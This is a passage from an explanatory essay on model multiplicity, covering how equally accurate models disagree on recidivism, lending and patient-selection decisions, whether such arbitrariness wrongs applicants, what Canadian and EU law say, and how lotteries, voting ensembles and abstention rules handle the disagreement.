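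Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, carried out such a search for RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. They assembled records of about 17,500 releases and built scoring models that add up whole-number points for each risk factor, with the constraint that progress in rehabilitation could never raise a person's score. Starting from ten different seeds, they looked for models almost as accurate as the best one found but with smaller differences in error rates between groups defined by age, sex and nationality.

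With a margin of one percentage point, the search produced 78 models. Two of them drawn at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people in the test data, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70%. For the other 30% or so, the prediction depended on the choice of model, even though all 78 met the requirements for accuracy and fairness.

The agreement could have been much lower. If each of the 78 models were wrong about 35% of people, as the ordinary scoring models were, and about the same number of models were wrong about each person, average agreement could be as low as 54%. Agreement was higher because the models' mistakes overlapped. Most of the disputed people had scores close to the threshold. The point values varied widely from model to model, so models that score people in quite different ways can still mostly agree. Singh and Castillo suggest that the extra requirements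 may have increased agreement by narrowing the set of models.

For people whose scores are still in dispute, the proposal is to use the lowest risk score that any of the models assigns. This follows the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant, since overestimating the risk harms that person. It settles the disputed cases without claiming that one of the 78 models is better than the rest. The table compares this lowest-risk policy with scoring models from before the search for fairer ones. A "gap" is the largest difference between two groups, in percentage points.

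| | Ordinary scoring models | Lowest-risk policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, test data | 64.6% | 71.2% |
| Non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as reoffenders, test data | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| Reoffenders missed, test data | 17.0% | 31.1% |
| Gap in wrongly labelled non-reoffenders, training data | 30.1 | 14.2 |
| Same gap, test data | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Gap in missed reoffenders, training data | 15.7 | 8.9 |
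| Same gap, test data | 5.9 | 5.9 |

The policy is more accurate overall, but it misses nearly twice as many reoffenders. Only 29% of the people in the test data reoffended, so predicting less risk for everyone tends to raise accuracy. Raising a single model's threshold might have achieved some of the same gain. The average of the policy's accuracy on reoffenders and on non-reoffenders was 70.6%, hardly more than the ordinary models' 70.0%, so the case for the policy rests mainly on the principle about doubt.

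The table also gives a reason for caution when selecting models for fairness, since the disparity on the training data was a poor guide to the disparity on new cases. On the training data, the ordinary models had a gap of 30.1 points in how often they wrongly labelled non-reoffenders. On people released in a later year, the gap was only 2.5 points, so the search had little left to improve.

Jain and colleagues cite research showing that models selected for being less discriminatory can become more discriminatory in use. The reasoning about the best of 100 seeds also applies to fairness. If most of the variation in the measured gap comes from the choice of test cases, a developer who keeps the model with the smallest gap will see most of the apparent improvement disappear on new cases.

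### Equally fair models that dispute every case

Adding fairness to the selection criteria may leave any amount of disagreement in place. Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, prove that for any error rate $\epsilon$ up to one half, there can be $m$ models with that error rate, each equally accurate for every demographic group, that together put this share of cases in dispute:

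$$\min(100\%,\; m\epsilon)$$

If each model is wrong about 5% of cases, more than 20 models are always enough to put every case in dispute. The proof constructs them directly. Take 1,000 people, 600 from one demographic group and 400 from another, and divide each group into 20 equal blocks. The first model is wrong about the first block of each group, which is 30 people from the larger group and 20 from the smaller. The second model is wrong about the second block of each, and so on. Every model is 95% accurate for both groups, so neither accuracy nor this kind of fairness can separate them. But for every one of the 1,000 people, one model gives a different answer from the other 19. (Exactly 20 models are enough here because the groups divide evenly.)

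The four classifiers work in the same way, since four models with 25% error each can together give every person conflicting predictions. If men and women were spread evenly across the four groups of points, each classifier would also be equally accurate for both sexes.

Long and colleagues prove only that such models can exist, not that a training procedure would produce them, and they allow models of any type. Any two of those 20 models disagree on only 10% of people, even though every case is in dispute among the 20.

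A fairness requirement can create a tie. In an example from Long and colleagues, a model approves everyone whose score is above a cut-off. A cut-off of 0 makes fewer mistakes than any other, but its error rates differ between two groups by 0.15 on average. If the developer requires a difference of at most 0.1, a cut-off of 0 is no longer allowed. The best remaining cut-offs are one below 0 and one above it, which are equally accurate and equally fair. People whose scores lie between the two are approved only if the developer chooses the lower one.

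Long and colleagues found something similar with real data. They trained ten random forests with different seeds to predict how American high-school students would perform, and the forests mostly agreed. The researchers then adjusted each forest with a standard method for making error rates more equal. Afterwards, the forests agreed on about half the students but split almost evenly on 20%.

On Brazilian college entrance exams, the fairness adjustments cut the average difference in error rates between racial groups from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. Two of the methods made the scores more stable across seeds for about half the students and much less stable for the rest. With a third method, the models agreed on 90% of students. A fairness requirement can increase or reduce disagreement, depending on the data and the method, so a developer has to measure disagreement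 separately. Ganesh (2025), in *Model Multiplicity for Responsible AI*, accepts that some arbitrariness is unavoidable, even though many good models give developers more freedom to select for other qualities.

### Fixed rules and the luck of the data

A developer could try to avoid the choice by always using seed 0 or a training method with no randomness. The same data would then always produce the same model.

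Fixing the seed in advance stops the developer from trying many seeds and keeping the one that gives a convenient result. But seed 0 has no more connection to good lending decisions than seed 1, so the reason for fixing a seed isn't a reason to prefer that particular one. Keeping the central model is a better-justified rule because it minimises expected churn, but it doesn't single out one of the four classifiers when they are equally likely.

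A training method that uses no randomness avoids this objection, but George, Needell and Ustun (2025) argue in *Observational Multiplicity* that chance still enters through the data. Suppose a borrower has an 80% chance of repaying. The bank's records will show only whether the borrower repaid, not the 80% chance. If the same borrowers could live through the same years again, some of the outcomes would differ, and the same method would return a different model, which the bank would have had just as much reason to use.

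George and colleagues measure how much this matters for each person by what they call regret. If $D'$ is the training data with its outcomes drawn again, and $f_{D'}(x)$ is the probability that the resulting model gives for person $x$, then

$$\text{regret}(x) = \text{Var}\big(f_{D'}(x)\big)$$

Nobody can rerun the past, so regret is estimated with a simulation. The simulation trains a model on the real data, uses its predicted probabilities to draw new outcomes for everyone, and trains a new model on those outcomes. After many repetitions, it calculates how much each person's prediction varies.

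Regret tends to be higher for people in small groups. If the $n$ people in a group have identical features that no one else has, and each has probability $p$ of missing a payment, regret is approximately $p(1-p)/n$. If $p$ is 20%, the standard deviation of the prediction is 0.4 percentage points for a group of 10,000 and 4 points for a group of 100.

They applied the method to about 13 million American home loans, predicting which borrowers would fall 30 days behind on a payment. For 98% of the loans, regret was below 0.0001, so the predicted probability had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The highest regret was 0.022, a standard deviation of about 15 points. Borrowers who had fallen behind were more likely to have high regret. These figures depend on the first model's probabilities being roughly right. In tests with simulated outcomes, where the true regret was known,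 the estimates generally followed it but were too low for some of the people with the highest values.

George and colleagues are right that a result isn't inevitable just because the method involves no chance. But the recorded outcomes are evidence about who repays, even if other outcomes were possible, while a seed is not evidence about anything. If a bank refuses an applicant because similar borrowers failed to repay, it has a reason, though perhaps a weak one if there were few such borrowers. It has no comparable reason if the refusal came from the seed. Other outcomes would also have produced models from other families. Observational multiplicity therefore shows how uncertain a prediction is, whereas a choice between seeds is arbitrary even if the data are beyond question.

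### How much the choice changes in practice

When a decision-maker has a fixed number of places to fill, the scores matter only through who ends up on the list. Jain and colleagues use the name "allocation multiplicity" for the existence of many lists that are equally good. If $n'$ of $n$ candidates are qualified and a list of $k$ people includes $k'$ qualified ones, the number of equally good lists is

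$$\binom{n'}{k'}\binom{n-n'}{k-k'}$$

If six of ten candidates are qualified, there are 60 ways to fill five places with four qualified people and one unqualified person. With hundreds of candidates, the number is enormous.

Jain and colleagues compared these possibilities with the results of equally good models, using data modelled on the records of a large American hospital. In each simulation, the hospital had to select some of 1,000 patients for a care programme, and patients qualified if they would have a certain number of chronic illnesses in the coming year. They produced many models in four ways, one of which was Ganesh and colleagues' shortcut of reshuffling the data and counting the network after each pass as a separate model.

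With 250 places and about 320 qualified patients, reshuffling produced 959 models with nearly the same loss, but they led to only 75 different lists of patients. On average, two of these lists shared about 99% of their patients. Lists from models trained on different resamplings of the data varied more but still shared 97%. Two lists drawn at random from all the equally good ones would share 80%. Between 10% and 30% of the qualified patients were on none of the lists, depending on how the researchers produced the models.

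Selecting for fairness didn't achieve much either. In the original lists, the Black patients were sicker than the White patients, which suggests that Black patients had to be sicker to get a place. The researchers looked for the list with the lowest ratio of Black to White patients' chronic illnesses. The lowest ratio they found was between 1.12 and 1.19, depending on the method, while an equally good list that took the sickest patients first had a ratio of 0.86. All the models gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients, so switching between them could not remove the bias.

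Comparing the models with all equally good lists makes them look worse than they are, because nobody could identify those lists without knowing who will be ill next year. Most of them were not real alternatives, since the hospital would have had no reason to expect them to do as well. The overlap between the models' lists is better evidence of how much depended on the choice of model. If separate training runs varied as little as the successive passes did, a new seed would have changed the outcome for about ten of the 1,000 patients, but separate runs might vary more.

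Jain and colleagues also tried leaving some decisions to chance. They gave three-quarters of the places to the patients with the highest scores, then filled the rest by a lottery among the next-highest scorers, weighted by score. The resulting lists varied more than those from reshuffling and matched on 94% of patients. On average, about 87% of the patients selected were qualified, only about two fewer out of 250 than with the reshuffled models.

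## Does an arbitrary choice wrong the person it goes against?

Suppose the bank from the previous section can find no reason to prefer any of the four classifiers. It uses model b and so refuses everyone in group (1,0), although they would all have repaid. An applicant from that group has been unlucky. Whether the bank has also wronged the applicant depends on what it owed them, which might be a loan, a good reason, a fair chance or nothing.

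### The complaint

Black and colleagues warn that the existence of equally accurate models with different answers may lead to "a crisis in justifiability". Set out in steps, the applicant's complaint is:

1. A bank that refuses someone a loan owes that person a justification for the way it decides.
2. The bank's justification for using model b is its accuracy.
3. Model a is just as accurate and would have approved the applicant.
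4. Accuracy therefore doesn't justify using model b instead of model a.
5. If the bank has no other reason for using model b, it hasn't justified the refusal.

The bank can truthfully say which features led model b to refuse the applicant, but that explanation doesn't answer this complaint, because it doesn't justify using model b. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) separate the reasons that move someone to act from the reasons that make the action right. They argue that people can trust a reliable model that nobody can explain, as long as someone can justify its use, whereas the applicant has an explanation but no justification.

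All 75 of the 100 people whom model b refuses could make this complaint, since each would have got approval from at least one of the other three models. Only 25 of the 75 would have repaid. If refusing someone whom an equally accurate model would have approved were enough to wrong them, the bank would have wronged the other 50 by correctly refusing them. The complaint is more plausible if it concerns how the bank chose its model. Black and colleagues take it this way, since they ask developers to consider and document their reasons and don't say that everyone whom another model would approve should get the loan.

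### No right to a particular model

In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim (2022) gives a reason to doubt that the applicant has lost anything they had a right to. Kim discusses developers who take race into account to make a model less biased against Black people. Some scholars assume that this discriminates against white people, some of whom may do worse under the revised model.

Kim replies that there was never a correct model for the revised one to depart from. *Race-Aware Algorithms* describes the decisions that go into a hiring model, such as what counts as a good employee, which data to use and how to handle missing records. Even a different random draw of training data can change the prediction for a particular person. Without a definitive model, it is hard to say who would have got the job, so the revision doesn't necessarily disturb anyone's settled expectations.

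This is a good answer to an applicant who claims a right to model a, but a weaker one to an applicant who claims a right to a reason, because the bank has no special right to model b either. Also, the choice Kim defends is made to reduce bias, whereas a choice between seeds has no purpose.

### Why an isolated decision may wrong nobody

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman offer the bank stronger support. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), they reject the complaint's first premise for most private lenders and employers. They go through the possible meanings of "arbitrary" and ask whether a choice that is arbitrary in any of those senses is a wrong.

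"Arbitrary" could mean unpredictable. If an employer advertises certain requirements and then ignores them, applicants who relied on the advertisement may have a grievance, but it is about something like a broken promise. "Arbitrary" could also mean following no rule. This hardly applies to a model, which is itself a rule and gives the same answer for the same input.

The remaining possibility is that the decision is unreasonable, which depends on whose interests set the standard. If the bank had a duty to serve the public or the applicant, it could wrong people by neglecting that duty, whether or not its decisions were arbitrary. Creel and Hellman therefore use the bank's own aims as the standard and count a decision as arbitrary if the bank's method serves those aims badly.

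A mistaken refusal doesn't show that the bank's method is arbitrary, since every method makes mistakes. The applicant would have to show that, on the available evidence, another method would serve the bank better overall. Even then, the applicant would be claiming that the bank owes other people a duty to pursue its own profits efficiently. Creel and Hellman find no basis for such a duty, and conclude that an isolated arbitrary decision doesn't in itself wrong anyone. Refusing someone because of race does wrong them, but arbitrariness can't be the reason, because using race can sometimes serve an employer's aims.

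Creel and Hellman give a similar answer to the objection that like cases deserve like treatment. People in groups (0,1) and (1,0) would all repay, yet model b approves only the first group. They argue that people are alike only in relation to some purpose, which here is finding those who will repay. The objection therefore amounts to the charge that the model could serve its purpose better. That charge fails against the four classifiers, because every linear classifier misclassifies at least one group.

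If a bank may use an inefficient model without wronging anyone, it may also use one of several equally efficient models. But this argument assumes that the bank has no duty to decide carefully.

### The due-process reply

Black and colleagues point out that many legal scholars want such a duty. These scholars take due process, the principle that people should get a fair procedure before a decision goes against them, and apply it to algorithmic decisions in general. They think the duty holds even when an applicant could go to another lender.

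American credit law offers some support. The Fair Credit Reporting Act sets standards for the accuracy and relevance of information in credit reports. That act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require lenders to give reasons for a refusal. Black and colleagues read these rules as protection against careless decisions, and the rules apply whether or not the applicant has other options.

Creel and Hellman understand the duty to give reasons differently. Reasons can expose discrimination, help people improve their next application, and let them correct false records, such as a bankruptcy that never happened. None of these purposes requires the lender to justify its choice of model. Black and colleagues accept that the two acts require only an explanation unless someone shows that the lender's method disadvantages a protected group.

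The reply therefore works best against a bank that never considered alternatives. A bank that trained model b on accurate records, compared it with the other three and documented the tie would have taken a good deal of care, but it would still have refused the applicant from group (1,0).

### One model used everywhere

Creel and Hellman take a different view when many institutions use the same model. An applicant whom one bank turns away can try another, but if every bank uses model b, they all refuse the same people. Being shut out of credit or work altogether can seriously limit a person's life, so it needs a justification, whether or not the model is arbitrary. Using a model that works well at least serves the lenders, though this may not be enough to justify the exclusion. When several models work equally well, the lenders' interests don't even explain why they should all use the same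 one.

The difference is easy to calculate with the four classifiers. Suppose a person applies to ten banks. Either all ten use a single model drawn at random from the four, or each bank draws its own.

| | Ten banks share one draw | Each bank draws separately |
|---|---|---|
| Average refusals for someone who would repay | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Chance that all ten refuse someone who would repay | 25% | About one in a million |
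| Chance that at least one approves someone who wouldn't repay | 25% | 94% |

Separate draws leave the average number of wrong refusals unchanged but almost eliminate complete exclusion. They also let nearly everyone who wouldn't repay find a bank that will lend to them, as the last row shows. Creel and Hellman concentrate on people whom models wrongly exclude, but lenders, and some borrowers, would have reason to care about these loans too.

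Variation between credit scores can be seen as a defect or a protection. Black and colleagues cite a study of 500,000 credit files, in which 29% of consumers had scores that differed by at least 50 points between the three American credit bureaus. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale treat this as evidence of arbitrary assessment. But it also means that a person with a low score from one bureau may still get credit from a lender that uses another.

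Separate seeds may give real institutions less independence than the table suggests. Creel and Hellman note that models from different companies can make the same mistakes if they learn from the same data. Models from one procedure can also share most of their mistakes, and a new seed helps only with the mistakes that depend on the seed. When one of Lockfisch and colleagues' chest X-ray models misread an image, another also misread it about nine times in ten.

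### When there is nowhere else to go

Creel and Hellman's main examples are lending and hiring, where people can usually apply elsewhere, but patients often don't have that option. Someone who needs a ventilator immediately has no time to try several hospitals, and someone whose scan a model wrongly reads as clear may not know there is anything to contest. One hospital's model can therefore harm a patient as much as a model shared by ten banks can harm a borrower.

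A hospital also has duties to its patients that a bank doesn't have to its applicants. By Creel and Hellman's reasoning, a hospital that neglected those duties would wrong the patient, even if the arbitrariness itself did not. They make a similar exception for criminal justice, where the stakes are so high that courts and other authorities have a duty to be accurate.

Babic and colleagues imagine an organ-allocation system that is fair except for one rule, which makes patients who drive red sports cars a tenth less likely to get a fair allocation. They think people who learned of the rule would lose trust in the system, however well they understood it. A training run's random seed has no more to do with medical need than the colour of a car does. But the hospital could drop the car rule and lose nothing, whereas any trained model it uses has to come from some seed.

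The duty to patients therefore probably doesn't forbid a hospital to use one of several equally good models, but it may require the hospital to find out which diagnoses depend on the choice and have a doctor recheck them. In one group of Lockfisch and colleagues' breast-ultrasound models, the diagnosis depended on the choice of model for half the images, so meeting the duty could be expensive.

### Fairness before and after the draw

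If the bank picked one of the four classifiers at random, it might answer the applicant that everyone faced the same one-in-four risk of a wrong decision. But the risk was equal only before the draw. Once the bank has picked model b, group (1,0) bears all 25 mistakes and the other three groups bear none.

Before the draw, everyone faces the same 25% risk of error, but their chances of getting a loan differ. Each person who would repay has a 75% chance of approval, because three of the four models approve them. Each person who wouldn't repay has a 25% chance, and an error in their case means getting a loan they shouldn't have got. Only the 50 people who would repay therefore risk a wrong refusal.

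Whether equal chances before a lottery make up for unequal outcomes after it is an old question. The philosopher John Broome gave an influential answer in 1990. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) builds on his answer to argue for leaving some decisions to chance.

Broome's theory starts from claims. A person has a claim to something if fairness is a reason for them to receive it, for example because they need or deserve it. Claims differ from rights, which settle what others must do, and from benefits, which no longer matter individually once the best total is known. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, simply giving it to one overrides the other's claim. A lottery gives the losing patient's claim what Broome calls "surrogate satisfaction", the next best thing to the kidney itself.

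Claims needn't be equal for this to apply. If two patients with equal claims should each have a 50% chance, it would be odd for one of them to have no chance at all because their claim was very slightly weaker. Broome therefore proposes a weighted lottery, in which stronger claims get better chances and weaker ones still get some. Jain and colleagues turn this into a procedure. If person $i$ has a claim of strength $c_i$, the probability of being picked first is

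$$P(i) = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

The organiser then removes the winner and repeats the draw until every place is filled. If three people with claims of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 compete for one place, their chances are 50%, 30% and 20%. Over ten such lotteries, the person with the weakest claim would have about an 11% chance of losing all ten ($0.8^{10}$), whereas under a strict ranking that person would lose every time.

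Jain and colleagues also argue for lotteries on the ground that nobody can measure claims exactly. A hospital might base claims on predicted life expectancy, which depends on the data, the chosen features and the model. A strict ranking treats these estimates as certain, so people whom the model underrates always lose. When good models disagree about someone, Jain and colleagues think it unfair to set that person's chances by one model picked without considering the others.

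### Does an equal chance answer the complaint?

A random choice among the four classifiers nearly meets Broome's conditions. People who would repay have a better chance of a loan than those who wouldn't, and nobody's chance is zero. But several features of the loan case weaken the comparison with the kidney case.

Scarcity is one difference. A hospital with one kidney must disappoint someone, however much it knows. A bank with enough money could lend to everyone who would repay if it could identify them, so the applicant in group (1,0) is denied the loan because of a mistake, not because a rival has an equal claim. It is also doubtful that someone who wouldn't repay has any claim to a loan for a lottery to satisfy.

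The timing of the draw also matters, because the bank draws once and may then use model b for years. Someone from group (1,0) who applies in the third year is certain to be refused, and the draw that supposedly gave them a chance took place before they applied. If the bank has since learned that people in this group repay, the fairness of the original draw does not excuse continuing to refuse them.

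The draw also has to be genuine. A developer who trains several models, looks at whom each would refuse, and then chooses one hasn't given applicants an equal chance. Even a genuine draw justifies only the procedure. If applicants had an equal chance beforehand, the bank didn't favour anyone, but an applicant who was wrongly refused still has reason to ask whether the bank could have avoided the mistake.

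### One draw for everyone or one for each person

The bank could spread the mistakes across the groups by picking one of the four classifiers at random for each application. Each group of 25 would then get about six wrong decisions on average, with a standard deviation of about two, instead of one group getting them all. The bank's expected accuracy would still be 75%.

| | One draw reused for everyone | Fresh draw for each person |
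|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of a wrong decision before any draw | 25% | 25% |
| Wrong decisions in the worst-hit group | 25 of 25 | Usually fewer than 12 of 25 |
| Chance that two people with identical features get different decisions | 0% | 37.5% |
| Chance of approval on reapplying, for someone who would repay and was refused | 0% | 75% |

Creel and Hellman recommend drawing a classifier at random for each decision to remedy the exclusion of the same people by many institutions. In their example, ten of 1,000 job applicants are well qualified. One classifier finds nine of them but misses Juan, while another finds nine but misses Alice. If every employer uses the first classifier, Juan never gets an interview. If the software draws a classifier for each decision, Juan and Alice both have a chance of an interview, and a good classifier still picked everyone who gets one.

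If a bank draws a new model for each decision, two identical applicants can get different answers on the same day. The bank would also have to limit repeat applications, because people who wouldn't repay could keep applying until they got a favourable model. Black and colleagues suggest drawing a new model each time for frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as which advertisement to show someone. For hiring and lending, they think people might prefer each firm to draw one model and apply it to everyone. This treats a firm's applicants consistently and still reduces the danger that all firms refuse the same people. Government agencies have a special legal duty to be consistent, so they would find it hard to defend drawing a new model for each decision.

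### What people say when asked

The only substantial survey evidence on this question comes from *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024). In a preliminary study, 199 people rated 18 possible uses of AI for how much was at stake and how uncertain the right answer was. Meyer and colleagues picked eight of these, including tumour detection, tax audits, job probation and airline seat upgrades, and surveyed 358 adults in the United States about one use each.

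Respondents first learned, from an example with pictures of cats and dogs, that two models can be equally good but make different mistakes. They then read about a planned AI system and rated on a seven-point scale whether it would make good and fair decisions, whether its use was appropriate, and whether they would be comfortable with it making decisions about them. They answered the same questions again after learning that a second model agreed with human experts just as often as the first but sometimes disagreed with the first.

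The news made no significant difference to the average rating ($p = 0.70$). Ratings of the decisions fell by 0.12 points, while ratings of whether it was appropriate to use the system rose by 0.13. Both changes are small, but the difference between them was statistically significant. Philosophers and computer scientists have mostly worried about whether the procedure is fair, but the respondents seem to have been slightly more concerned about the outcomes.

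Respondents had much stronger opinions about what should happen when the two models disagree. Each made eight choices between pairs of methods. A method that people neither liked nor disliked would win half of its pairings.

| When the models disagree | Share of pairings won |
|---|---|
| A human expert decides | 80% |
| Train a more complex model and use its answer | About 60% |
| Give the person the favourable outcome (where feasible) | About 58% |
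| Keep using the original model | About 42% |
| Give the person the unfavourable outcome | About 33% |
| Choose the outcome at random | 28% |

Meyer and colleagues note that someone who faces a decision only once has no mathematical reason to prefer the original model to a random outcome, since either could go against them. Respondents preferred the original model anyway, perhaps because it seems more predictable or easier to hold to account. Before seeing the list of methods, they had described in their own words how to settle a disagreement. Of the 358 respondents, 244 mentioned a human expert and only ten suggested chance, half of them for seat upgrades.

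The survey doesn't settle the applicant's case. Lending was not among the eight uses. Meyer and colleagues expect the choice of model to seem less fair to people who learn that it affected their own result, but no participant was in that position. Every description also said that the organisation had checked the AI against human experts, which may have made experts look like the natural judges. The random option left the outcome to chance, which gives less weight to the evidence than drawing one of several good models or holding one of Broome's weighted lotteries. Still, customers may not accept a bank's defence that its choice was a fair lottery.

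### Canadian and European law

Even if arbitrariness wrongs nobody in particular, it could be unlawful if it affects some groups more than others. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues, 2024) argues that greater arbitrariness for a protected group can count as an adverse impact, and so as employment discrimination, under Canadian law. Several studies have found such differences between groups. In one of Marx and colleagues' datasets, for instance, the share of people affected by the choice of model was about twice as high among African-Americans as among white people.

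Part of the harm that Ganesh and colleagues describe is a loss of predictability. Job applicants whose results depend on the choice of model can't tell which applications are worth their effort. If they follow advice on how to improve their chances, the next update of the model may make that advice useless.

This argument is in tension with the case for lotteries. Suppose two groups each have 100 qualified applicants, and every model wrongly rejects ten from each. In the first group, all the models reject the same ten people. In the second, each model rejects a different ten. The second group faces more arbitrariness, but if employers use different models, its members can find work elsewhere, while the same ten people in the first group are rejected everywhere. Greater arbitrariness may therefore be an advantage in some labour markets. A court would need evidence that arbitrariness had harmed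 the group, and Ganesh and colleagues themselves note a lack of legal arguments against its effects.

European law may give individuals a claim to information instead. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in employment, education and access to essential services. Frohnapfel and colleagues focus on its accuracy rules. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Under Article 11 and Annex IV, the provider (the company that develops the system) must document "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons". Article 13 requires the provider to tell the organisations that use the system about its performance for specific persons "when appropriate".

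Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude that a single accuracy figure for a whole dataset isn't enough. They propose that providers also supply a way to calculate the conflict ratio, which is the share of good models that disagree with the majority about a person's case. An employer could then see that the models were evenly split on an applicant and decide not to rely on the system. They leave the calculation to the employer because the provider usually can't know in advance whom the system will assess.

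A provider could dispute this reading by arguing that figures for groups are enough, since both provisions refer to "specific persons or groups of persons". Frohnapfel and colleagues also accept that their proposal goes beyond the current obligations of organisations that use these systems. When they wrote, the rules for high-risk systems had not yet taken effect, EU legislators were considering amendments, and no court had settled what the provisions mean.

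Even on this reading, the applicant in group (1,0) would get information but not a loan, and the information might not help much. For every person, exactly one of the four classifiers disagrees with the other three, so the conflict ratio is 0.25 for all 100 people, including the 75 whom model b judges correctly.

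## Can several models be used instead of one?

A bank that can't justify preferring one model to another could use several and give each applicant the decision that most of them produce, so that no outcome depends on a single seed. Majority voting makes most decisions more stable and tends to make them more accurate. But it helps little when the models are almost evenly split on an applicant, and it can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

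### How a vote steadies a decision

Suppose a share $q$ of the family would approve an applicant, where $q$ is more than half. The bank draws $K$ models independently, with $K$ odd to avoid ties. The vote goes against the family's majority if fewer than half of the models approve, which happens with probability

$$\sum_{j=0}^{(K-1)/2}\binom{K}{j}\,q^j(1-q)^{K-j}$$

| Share of the family that would approve | One model rejects | A vote of 11 rejects | A vote of 101 rejects |
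|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 45% | 37% | 16% |
| 60% | 40% | 25% | 2% |
| 80% | 20% | 1% | Almost never |

If the family is evenly split, using more models doesn't help, because there is no majority to find. If the split is very close, it takes many models to find the majority. For example, when 51% of the family agrees, it takes about 10,000 models to reduce the risk of misidentifying the majority to 2%.

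The bank could also average the models' scores. Suppose it approves anyone above 0.5, and three models score an applicant at 0.45, 0.45 and 0.90. A majority vote would reject the applicant, but the average is 0.60, so averaging would approve them. Averaging uses more information than counting votes, but it lets one extreme score outweigh two scores near the threshold. Cooper and colleagues tried both methods and saw no major difference.

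Voting makes decisions steadier, but whether it also makes them better depends on how often the majority is right. In a calibrated family, if 60% of the models answer yes on a group of cases, yes is the right answer in 60% of those cases. A single model is right on 52% of the cases on average ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$), and a large vote is right on 60%. The gain from voting is largest, at 12.5 percentage points, when three-quarters of the models agree.

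Someone whom most of the models misjudge is worse off under a majority vote than under one model picked at random. If only 40% of the models would correctly approve an applicant, that person has a 40% chance of getting a loan under one random model, but a 2% chance under a vote of 101 random models.

The four linear classifiers show both effects. If the procedure returns each of them for a quarter of its seeds, one model makes 25 mistakes on the 100 points, a vote of three models makes about 16 on average, and a vote of 11 makes about three. If the procedure returns model a for 97 of every 100 seeds, a vote almost always repeats model a's 25 mistakes.

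### Referring the close cases to a person

A plain vote treats a result of 51 to 50 like a unanimous one. In 2023, Cooper and colleagues proposed a rule that decides only when the models agree strongly enough:

1. Resample the training data 101 times and train a model on each version.
2. Collect the 101 predictions for a new person.
3. Calculate the person's self-consistency, the probability that two of the models agree.
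4. If it is at least 0.75, give the majority's answer. Otherwise abstain, and leave the decision to some other process, such as a human reviewer.

With 101 models, a self-consistency threshold of 0.75 requires at least 87 to agree. Developers can choose a different threshold. They can also apply the rule to the effect of the seed alone by training all the models on the same data with different seeds.

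On an older version of the census income data, single random forests were wrong about 17% of the time. The ensemble was wrong on 8% of the people it classified, and the error rate was close to 40% among those on whom it abstained. Judging from these figures, it abstained on roughly a quarter of people. Part of the improvement therefore came from leaving out the hardest cases, and reviewers would be given people whom the data describe poorly.

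On COMPAS, almost half the people would fall below the threshold. To reduce abstentions, Cooper and colleagues also tried a version in which each of the 101 votes was the majority vote of many models. It abstained less often on the income data, but its error on the people it classified was 14% instead of 8%.

The second version can make a divided case look settled. Suppose 60% of the models in the family would approve someone, and each voter returns the majority vote of 101 independent models. About 98% of these voters approve, so self-consistency rises from 0.52 to 0.96 and the ensemble gives an answer, even though the individual models are still split 60 to 40.

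Abstention also depends on how much the models disagree, not on whether they are wrong. If the four classifiers are equally likely, self-consistency is 0.625 on every point, so the rule abstains on nearly all of them, even though the majority is right about all 100. If the procedure returns model a for 97 of every 100 seeds, self-consistency is at least 0.94 on every point, so the rule decides every case and gets 25 wrong.

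### Choosing which predictions to check

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* proposes a different test for when to call in a person. It takes the distance of the average score from 0.5 and subtracts the amount by which the models' scores move when the input changes slightly:

$$c(x) = \left|\bar f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \frac{1}{KS}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\left|f_k(x) - f_k(v_j)\right|$$

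Here $f_k(x)$ is model $k$'s score, $\bar f(x)$ is the average over $K$ models, and $v_1, \dots, v_S$ are slightly altered copies of the case. If the average score is 0.8 and small changes move the scores by 0.1 on average, $c$ is 0.2. A person reviews any case whose $c$ is below a threshold.

In the main example, the researchers fine-tuned BERT with many seeds to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, and kept 100 models whose error was within three percentage points of the best. They then drew 500 ensembles of each of several sizes. About 40% of the wrong answers went unreviewed with a single model, about 25% with three models, and about 15% with all 100. Ten models were enough for most of this improvement. Since the error rate was about 17%, unreviewed mistakes made up roughly 7% of all cases with one model and under 3% with 100.

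This protection takes a lot of human work. The researchers allowed the share of cases under review to exceed the error rate by up to 15 percentage points, so people might check nearly a third of all cases. Larger ensembles also flagged more correct answers for review. The calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right, which is doubtful for hard cases.

### Using disagreement to correct the models

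Voting and abstention do not change the models. But Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that a large disagreement between models is evidence that at least one needs correcting.

Suppose two models each give a probability that an applicant will repay, and their answers differ by more than $\epsilon$ for a share $\alpha$ of people. Nobody can observe one person's probability, since each person either repays or doesn't. But the average over a large group is observable, and this is enough for the argument:

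1. Divide the disputed people into those for whom the first model gives the higher probability and those for whom the second does. One of these groups contains at least $\alpha/2$ of the population.
2. In that group, the two models' average predictions differ by more than $\epsilon$. The share who actually repaid must therefore be at least $\epsilon/2$ away from one of the averages, which shows that model to be wrong.
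3. Shift all of that model's predictions for the group by the same amount, so that their average matches the outcomes.
4. Repeat until the models differ by more than $\epsilon$ for fewer than a share $\alpha$ of people.

If the group makes up a share $\mu$ of the population and the shift is $\Delta$, the correction lowers the model's average squared error by exactly

$$\mu\,\Delta^2 \;\ge\; \frac{\alpha}{2}\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\alpha\epsilon^2}{8}$$

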